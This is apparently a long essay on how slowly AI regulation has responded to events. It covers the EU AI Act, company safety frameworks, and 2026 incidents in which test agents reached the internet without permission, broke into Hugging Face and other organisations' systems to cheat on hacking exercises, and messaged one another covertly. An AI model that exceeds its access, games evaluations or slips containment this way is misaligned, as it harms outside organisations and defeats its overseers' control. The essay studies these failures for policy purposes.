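The Commission set out its approach in a policy paper in February 2020 and proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, immigration and critical infrastructure. It also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording). It placed no new duties on most other uses.

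A system's category depended largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* traces the idea to EU product safety law. The approach works well for a lift or a medical scanner, because the manufacturer decides what the product is for and can test it for that use.

Regulating AI by its use also suited the scandals of the time, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) show in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was mainly a statistical regression, and its general score used six variables. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had correlated people's Facebook likes with their personality traits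 to target political messages. Both cases involved simple statistics with a known use, so it made sense to regulate the use and the quality of the data.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did not fit this scheme. One customer might use it to write advertisements and another to screen job applicants. OpenAI could not foresee all these uses, and a customer who chose a risky one could not inspect the model or retrain it. Treating every such model as high-risk would burden harmless uses, while regulating only the customers would impose duties on people who lacked the information to carry them out.

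GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal, so the Commission could have taken it into account. Boine and Rolnick attribute the omission to path dependence, meaning that officials kept to the approach they had settled on in the policy paper. This is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, except that the law, rather than the technology, became hard to change.

### Repairs during the negotiations

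Specialists seem to have noticed the AI Act's gap on general-purpose models before ChatGPT's release, although the usual account, which Boine and Rolnick share, is that ChatGPT revealed the gap and lawmakers then hurried to fill it. France, which chaired the meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2022, had already proposed a definition of general-purpose AI, according to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Shortly before ChatGPT's release, a briefing by Mozilla (2022), the organization behind the Firefox browser, described the subject as increasingly contentious.

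OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. On 6 December the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted a position that included rules for general-purpose AI. Six days was too short to have written them in response to ChatGPT. But the Council left the hardest part, the details of how some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, to a later measure that would follow consultation and an impact assessment.

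ChatGPT mainly made the question politically urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", its term for models that other companies adapt to many uses. It wanted developers to find problems such as language bias before a model spread into hundreds of products. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged Parliament's text. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

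The compromise left the risk categories in place and added separate duties for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers must document how they built their models, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

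### The computing-power threshold

Legislators needed a way to identify models with systemic risk before they caused harm, so they chose to measure the computation used in training. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

A common approximation for the computation used to train a language model is *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or about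 3 per cent of the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

Like Mary Warnock's 14-day limit for embryo research, the computation threshold is a number that inspectors can check. A company can also estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But computation is only an indirect indicator of danger. As developers learn to achieve the same ability with less computation, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. The Commission can therefore revise the threshold or add individual models that fall below it.

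This kind of delegation lets officials update a law without repeating the full legislative procedure. In *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg recommended it for the list of high-risk uses. She acknowledged that it somewhat reduces democratic legitimacy, although Parliament and the Council can still object to a change.

The rules lawmakers added after a general-purpose model surprised them can also miss dangerous models that have too few uses to qualify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model that designs proteins and could make it easier to build biological weapons. The Act can require a developer to reduce that danger, for instance by restricting access, but only if the model counts as general-purpose. The paper concludes that ESM3 probably cannot qualify, because the Act's wording is ambiguous and the Commission's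 guidelines interpret it narrowly.

### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts, advised by companies and campaign groups, drafted a code of practice to provide that detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The experts finished it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

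The code is soft law with some legal value. A company can use it to show that it meets its obligations, but following it does not create a "presumption of conformity", the stronger protection that official EU standards offer. Companies may also decline to sign, as Meta did. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* objects that the code does not address a deeper problem with the Act's conception of general-purpose AI.

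The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules during the first year the rules applied. Its AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That was three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply on the same day. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the law did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

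| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date | Time from proposal to current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Fines for general-purpose providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses, for example in education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
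| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and many governments had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, a company would have to guess what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight, and might pay for work it later had to redo. Politicians also wanted to help European business. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

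AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarizes a joint analysis by several campaign groups, replies that companies already use these systems in workplaces, schools, policing and the justice system. The groups say the Commission should have finished the standards and supported enforcement instead of reopening the law. They also complain that the Commission made no proper impact assessment. They fear that companies will treat the introduction of any new law as a second chance to weaken it. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, adds in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the Act undermines the work of businesses that had prepared on time.

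By the summer of 2026 there was a strong case for some delay, because the standards did not exist and could not be produced within weeks. But the postponement reduces protection for longer than 16 months, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The amendment extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A later deadline therefore gives companies more time to put products on the market that may remain exempt for years.

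The pacing problem explains little of this delay. Although AI changed quickly between 2021 and 2026, the amendment attributes the delay to standards bodies and national governments missing their own deadlines.

### Eleven months to a ban

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok generated thousands of such images, including some of minors, causing an international outcry. Parliament backed a ban in March, and negotiators agreed on one on 7 May. It has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the outcry. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

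The ban moved quickly partly because the harm was already obvious, so nobody had to predict what the technology might do. The victims were identifiable, and few politicians wanted to defend the product. The ban also needed no technical standards. It requires providers to take "reasonable and adequate" measures, such as training a model to refuse these requests or filtering its output. Lawmakers kept the ban narrow. It covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, and it leaves developers free to build the underlying image technology.

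Supporters could also add the ban without waiting for a new proposal, because the Omnibus was already going through Parliament and had to pass before August. AlgorithmWatch accepts that the harm is severe but objects to this shortcut, because the Act already has a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

In one respect, the ban handles general-purpose AI better than the original Act did. It covers tools made for nudification and any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images because its provider has not installed adequate safeguards. Grok's developer could not avoid the ban by saying it had intended the chatbot for something else. This test works because lawmakers could name the outcome they wanted to prevent, and it would be harder to write one for harms that nobody has yet described.

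Enforcement is weaker. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Belgian parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because authorities were not yet in place, but they applied the ban anyway.

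The ban also looks slow when measured from the arrival of the technology. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and its creator withdrew it within days after a public outcry. In July 2021 *Tackling Deepfakes in European Policy*, a study for the European Parliament, suggested that lawmakers clarify which uses of deepfakes the AI Act would prohibit. The Act as passed in 2024 only required people to label deepfakes, which does little for someone whose fake nude is circulating. A separate directive that year required governments to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

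### Too late or too early

Days after the December 2023 compromise, Emborg used the Act in Verfassungsblog as an example of the pacing problem, because its first draft did not anticipate ChatGPT. METR's estimates of AI progress support her point. Even at the slowest estimate, a doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown about 160-fold between the Commission's proposal and the day the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

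Others think the Act came before the standards and evidence were ready, and the postponement supports this view. Legislators set a date for the high-risk duties without knowing whether the standards would be ready by then. The Commission had also committed itself to regulating AI by its intended use before it understood general-purpose models. Adam Thierer, who favours waiting for evidence of harm, could argue that a later draft would have needed fewer corrections.

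A later draft would probably have fitted the technology better but arrived too late to be of much use. If the Commission had waited until January 2023 and then needed the same four years and three months, the first duties for general-purpose models would have applied in April 2027 instead of August 2025. The early bill had faults, but it gave negotiators a text to amend when ChatGPT appeared, just as the Omnibus gave them one for adding the nudification ban.

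Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but warn that its success depends on enforcement. Calling it proactive is fair for the general-purpose duties, which require developers to look for risks that have not yet caused harm. It is less convincing for the high-risk duties, because ProPublica had published its findings about COMPAS five years before the Commission proposed the Act.

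Europeans did have some protection in the meantime. EU data-protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018, and Italy's data regulator used it to block ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. Existing law covered the new product first, as Lyria Bennett Moses would expect. But that law concerns personal data and does not require a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

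### The five dates

For high-risk uses, the table starts in 2012, when the success of the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. No single invention marks the beginning of these uses.

| | High-risk uses, EU | General-purpose models, EU | Nudification tools, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical event | 2012 (AlexNet) | June 2020 (GPT-3); November 2022 (ChatGPT) | June 2019 (DeepNude); January 2026 (Grok) |
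| First published warning | May 2016 or earlier | February 2019 or earlier | June 2019 or earlier |
| First guideline | April 2019 (expert group) | April 2019 (all AI); July 2025 (code of practice) | July 2021 (study for Parliament) |
| First binding rule | 2024 (AI Act) | 2024 (AI Act) | 2024 (sharing of images); July 2026 (tools) |
| Day the rule applied | Due 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 (tools) |

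A warning about general-purpose models came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it feared misuse. The EU's duties for such models took effect five years and two months after GPT-3's release, or two years and eight months after ChatGPT's. The ban on nudification tools came almost seven and a half years after DeepNude. If the duties for high-risk systems begin on schedule, they will do so more than eleven years after the report on COMPAS.

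## AI companies' own safety rules and the incidents of 2026

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, companies building frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general ability) began writing their own safety rules. These rules are soft law, although California has made parts of them enforceable. In July 2026 it emerged that AI models had broken into real organizations' computers while companies were testing them. The companies changed their rules within weeks, much faster than any legislature could have acted, but they had overlooked the warning signs for months.

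### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's framework in May 2024. All three rely on if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, then chooses tests for it and sets a threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before it continues training. In the early versions, the companies promised to stop if they could not provide the safeguards.

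The approach delays expensive precautions until a model needs them. It also lets people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive agree on what to do if one does. Anthropic based its levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, and the principle resembles the one adopted at Asilomar, which was to match containment to risk. A company's threshold is useful only to the extent that its tests can show when a model has reached it.

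Some thresholds have had practical effects. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability. It then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and tests.

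The early frameworks focused on people who might misuse a model. In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic noted that its policy had so far taken effect mainly for misuse, and that its commitments on harm a model might cause by itself applied to future models. In the 2026 breaches, the models caused harm by themselves, and nobody had asked them to attack real organizations.

### From promises to state law

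In July 2023 seven American companies promised President Biden that outsiders would test their models before release. That October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, but nobody could penalize those that had not.

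California's legislature passed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

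SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies have also started to separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond the law. The new document's risk procedures cover released models but apply to internally used models only in some cases, and the model that did most of the damage two months later was never intended for release.

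### Commitments that the companies loosened

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules to allow itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. In the same revision it stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying that its rules for users and for the models' behaviour would deal with it.

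Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists this in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as one of nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has since defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. The same version also introduced regular public risk reports, which gave outsiders more information.

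Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous edition. An update doesn't necessarily weaken a threshold, because a company may find that its original definition was impossible to test. But outsiders have to take the company's reasons partly on trust when it both sets the threshold and builds the model.

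Both companies pointed to competitors to justify weakening their promises to hold back. A company that stops alone does lose ground to its rivals, which may be less careful. British embryo researchers could not make this argument when their techniques reached the 14-day limit, because the law bound every laboratory in the country.

### Models that left their tests

Companies give AI models hacking exercises to learn whether the models could help criminals. The model has to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the public version's safeguards to measure everything the model can do. This is safe only if the exercise has no connection to real systems.

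OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the most serious case. On 12 May, during training, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) left a message for other agents, which were supposed to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the tests continued. They also continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. The investigation's leaders did not know about the messages, so they repaired the service and let testing continue.

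By 8 July the agents were online again. From 10 July they used stolen access to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to their exercises. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked it to the breach the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

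OpenAI found that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Some agents carried on for days after finding an answer, on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program required more. OpenAI also discovered that similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, which had sometimes rewarded it. The company's records contained evidence of this, but nobody had looked for it in time.

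OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, first in April. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a contractor's exercises were connected by mistake. One model identified its target as real and continued anyway, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

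A similar failure at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that government testers are not automatically more careful than companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time.

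There had been earlier warnings. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1, given a broken hacking exercise, got the answer through a fault in the test set-up. The company called this benign but said it showed elements of power-seeking. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of agents going rogue inside four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the breaches.

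### Days and weeks instead of years

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first three cases | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new monitoring | 28 |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report; separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research | 36 |
| 29 September | White House accord | 70 |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces embedded evaluators | 86 |
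| 18 November | OpenAI publishes rules covering training, internal use and release | 120 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took four years and three months from proposal to application. California's SB 53 took effect almost two years after the state's first bill on frontier models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it slightly more than doubles in 120 days.

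OpenAI's August changes delayed training and required more computing power. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Automated monitors now examine what the models do and what they write while reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models they watch. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. In July, the agents had been active for 11 days after regaining internet access when an alarm led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. However, research cited by Fortune (2026) shows that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims.

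These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, an internal research model gained limited internet access, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company announced the pause several days after it began, and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it expected to need to pause again.

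On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe. The company doubts that AI developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those engineers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* then set out the November rules. Frontier training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually try to break its containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A model also has to pass one review before staff may use it and another before release.

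The White House acted more slowly and less firmly than the companies. On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, although it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) observes that several of the practices were already in place. The accord therefore required little change, as did the voluntary limit on leaded petrol in the 1920s.

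A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. Painter (2026), METR's president, stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. Under Liu's definition of institutional lag, neither a voluntary accord nor a hearing counts as a substantive response, so the federal government's delay has not ended.

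### What the companies' speed achieved

Both companies responded quickly but detected the incidents late. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days after its alarm, but eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet. Anthropic found its first three cases within a day of starting to look, but the earliest was about three months old. Liu would call this delay in detection observational lag, and here it was much longer than the companies' response times.

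Speed also made the first accounts less reliable. Anthropic had used an automated search so it could publish quickly, and the search missed some relevant records. In August its staff found a fourth case, dating from January. They then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July the company had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

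The disclosures were still useful. Anthropic might not have found its cases for months if OpenAI had kept quiet, and both companies published embarrassing details that the law might not have required them to disclose. California mainly requires companies to report incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophe. Companies must also report models that deceive their developers to evade control, but only in limited circumstances. The Next Web also doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover a model that a company uses only internally.

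### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check a company's account of an incident only if the company gives them access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings, which fell outside that period.

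Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models still had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

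If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, there is less reason for reassurance each time the company trains a more capable one. The review covered models as of July, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

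Five days earlier Anthropic had announced a stronger arrangement, in which six METR staff would become embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could make narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

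METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR could share its main conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing the evidence might speed up the progress that worries METR, but without it readers have to trust METR's judgement.

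In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An if-then commitment offers little protection if experts with good access cannot tell whether a model has met the condition.

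Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. However, bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run.

### Whether companies should regulate themselves

Companies know their models best and can change a rule in an afternoon. The European Parliament's staff could not have discovered the messages between OpenAI's agents, let alone written a rule about them by August. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. Legislators have borrowed from the company frameworks, and Anthropic supported SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular. In its policy proposals, OpenAI promises to work on common standards "with or without government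 support" and argues that these should include ways to decide when development must slow or stop.

Events in 2026 also weaken the charge that companies never make real sacrifices. OpenAI paused twice and gave up computing power that it could have used for new models. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But it too reported slowing some training, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

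The main objection to companies' own safety rules is that a company can withdraw them. Five months before the breaches came to light, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, and no law prevented it. The scientists at Asilomar also wrote their own rules, but the National Institutes of Health soon made those rules a condition of funding. No funder has comparable power over AI companies. Most of the new rules of 2026 also came after a public failure, although outside researchers and some employees had warned of the risk beforehand.

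Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can help develop technical standards. She thinks governments or others will then have to enforce these standards across the industry and between countries. A law passed now, before those standards exist, would lack agreed tests, much as the EU's duties for high-risk systems lacked standards.

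That problem does not justify leaving everything to the companies. Legislators can require them to report incidents promptly, preserve records and give evaluators access without deciding what makes a model safe. These duties would shorten the slowest part of the response, and they would also bind the competitors whose conduct the companies cite when they weaken their own promises. Detailed technical rules fit better in soft law for now because they may need quick revision, as OpenAI's August safeguards did within weeks.

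### The five dates

| | Severe risks from frontier models, United States | Models entering real systems during tests, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technical event | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | January 2026 (earliest known Claude case); July 2026 (Hugging Face) |
| First published warning | February 2019 or earlier | September 2024 or earlier |
| First guideline | July 2023 (White House commitments); September 2023 (first company framework) | August 2026 (OpenAI's own rules); September 2026 (White House accord) |
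| First binding rule | October 2023 (federal reporting order, later revoked); September 2025 (SB 53) | None specific to such tests |
| Day the rule applied | January 2024 (reporting order); 1 January 2026 (SB 53) | Not applicable |

The first company safety framework came ten months after ChatGPT's release, and SB 53 took effect three years and one month after the release. Four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI issued rules for models that enter real systems during tests. This was seven months after the earliest known case of a model doing so and almost two years after the warning about o1.

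## Raising safety's share of AI spending and computing power

After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI set aside computing power for monitors that watch its models. It cannot use the same chips to train a more capable model, so it gives up some progress in return for safety. Safety research makes AI systems more reliable, controllable or resistant to misuse without mainly making them more capable. It involves the same trade-off because it competes for chips, money and staff with capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Several proposals would guarantee safety a larger share in advance, so that managers do not decide it project by project. Nobody knows exactly how large the share is now.

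### What safety receives now

The easiest way to measure safety's share of AI research is to count papers. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety accounted for 2 per cent of AI research, according to Semafor. Among 172,621 papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the figure was 5 per cent. Those papers appeared before ChatGPT, and the share has probably risen since. Any such count also depends on how safety research is defined. A paper on why self-driving cars misread signs in fog could be classed as safety research or ordinary engineering.

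Counts of papers also miss unpublished work inside companies. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field (2026) found that companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even how long they trained several of their largest models.

No reliable industry-wide figure exists for how many staff work on safety. Companies would first have to agree on who counts. An engineer who builds a monitor for hacking attempts clearly does, but the case is less clear for a colleague who makes the model follow instructions more reliably, since customers want that too.

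Spending on safety is equally hard to trace. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides AI companies' spending into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, which spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, Epoch AI cannot separate staff costs from other spending.

The most recent figure is for computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a set of public metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and published its own results. It estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate covers one company for one week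 and relies on "best-effort" labels. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the percentage does not measure its total effort on safety (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

Even a small share of AI spending can be a large sum. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research took 60 per cent of that, as one estimate for 2025 suggests, and safety took 6 per cent of the research share, computing for safety would have cost about $360 million in three months, more than the genome programme's ethics grants cost in their first 24 years.

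### A third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The signatories, who included some of the most cited researchers in AI, argued that several problems need scientific breakthroughs. For example, nobody has a dependable way to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

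A company that spends 6 of every 100 research dollars on safety could reach the target in two ways. It could keep its total budget fixed, raise safety spending to 33 dollars and cut capabilities research from 94 dollars to 67, a fall of 29 per cent. Or it could keep capabilities research at 94 dollars and raise safety spending almost eightfold, to 47 dollars, which would increase its total budget to 141 dollars.

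Only the first way necessarily slows progress at the frontier. In Gan's model, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so a 29 per cent cut in computing power would reduce the speed by about 16 per cent. People who support the one-third target could therefore disagree about whether capabilities research should slow down.

Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, devotes less than a fifth of the proposed share of its computing power to safety. Gan notes that the White House accord of September 2026 set no share for safety research.

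### OpenAI's 20 per cent

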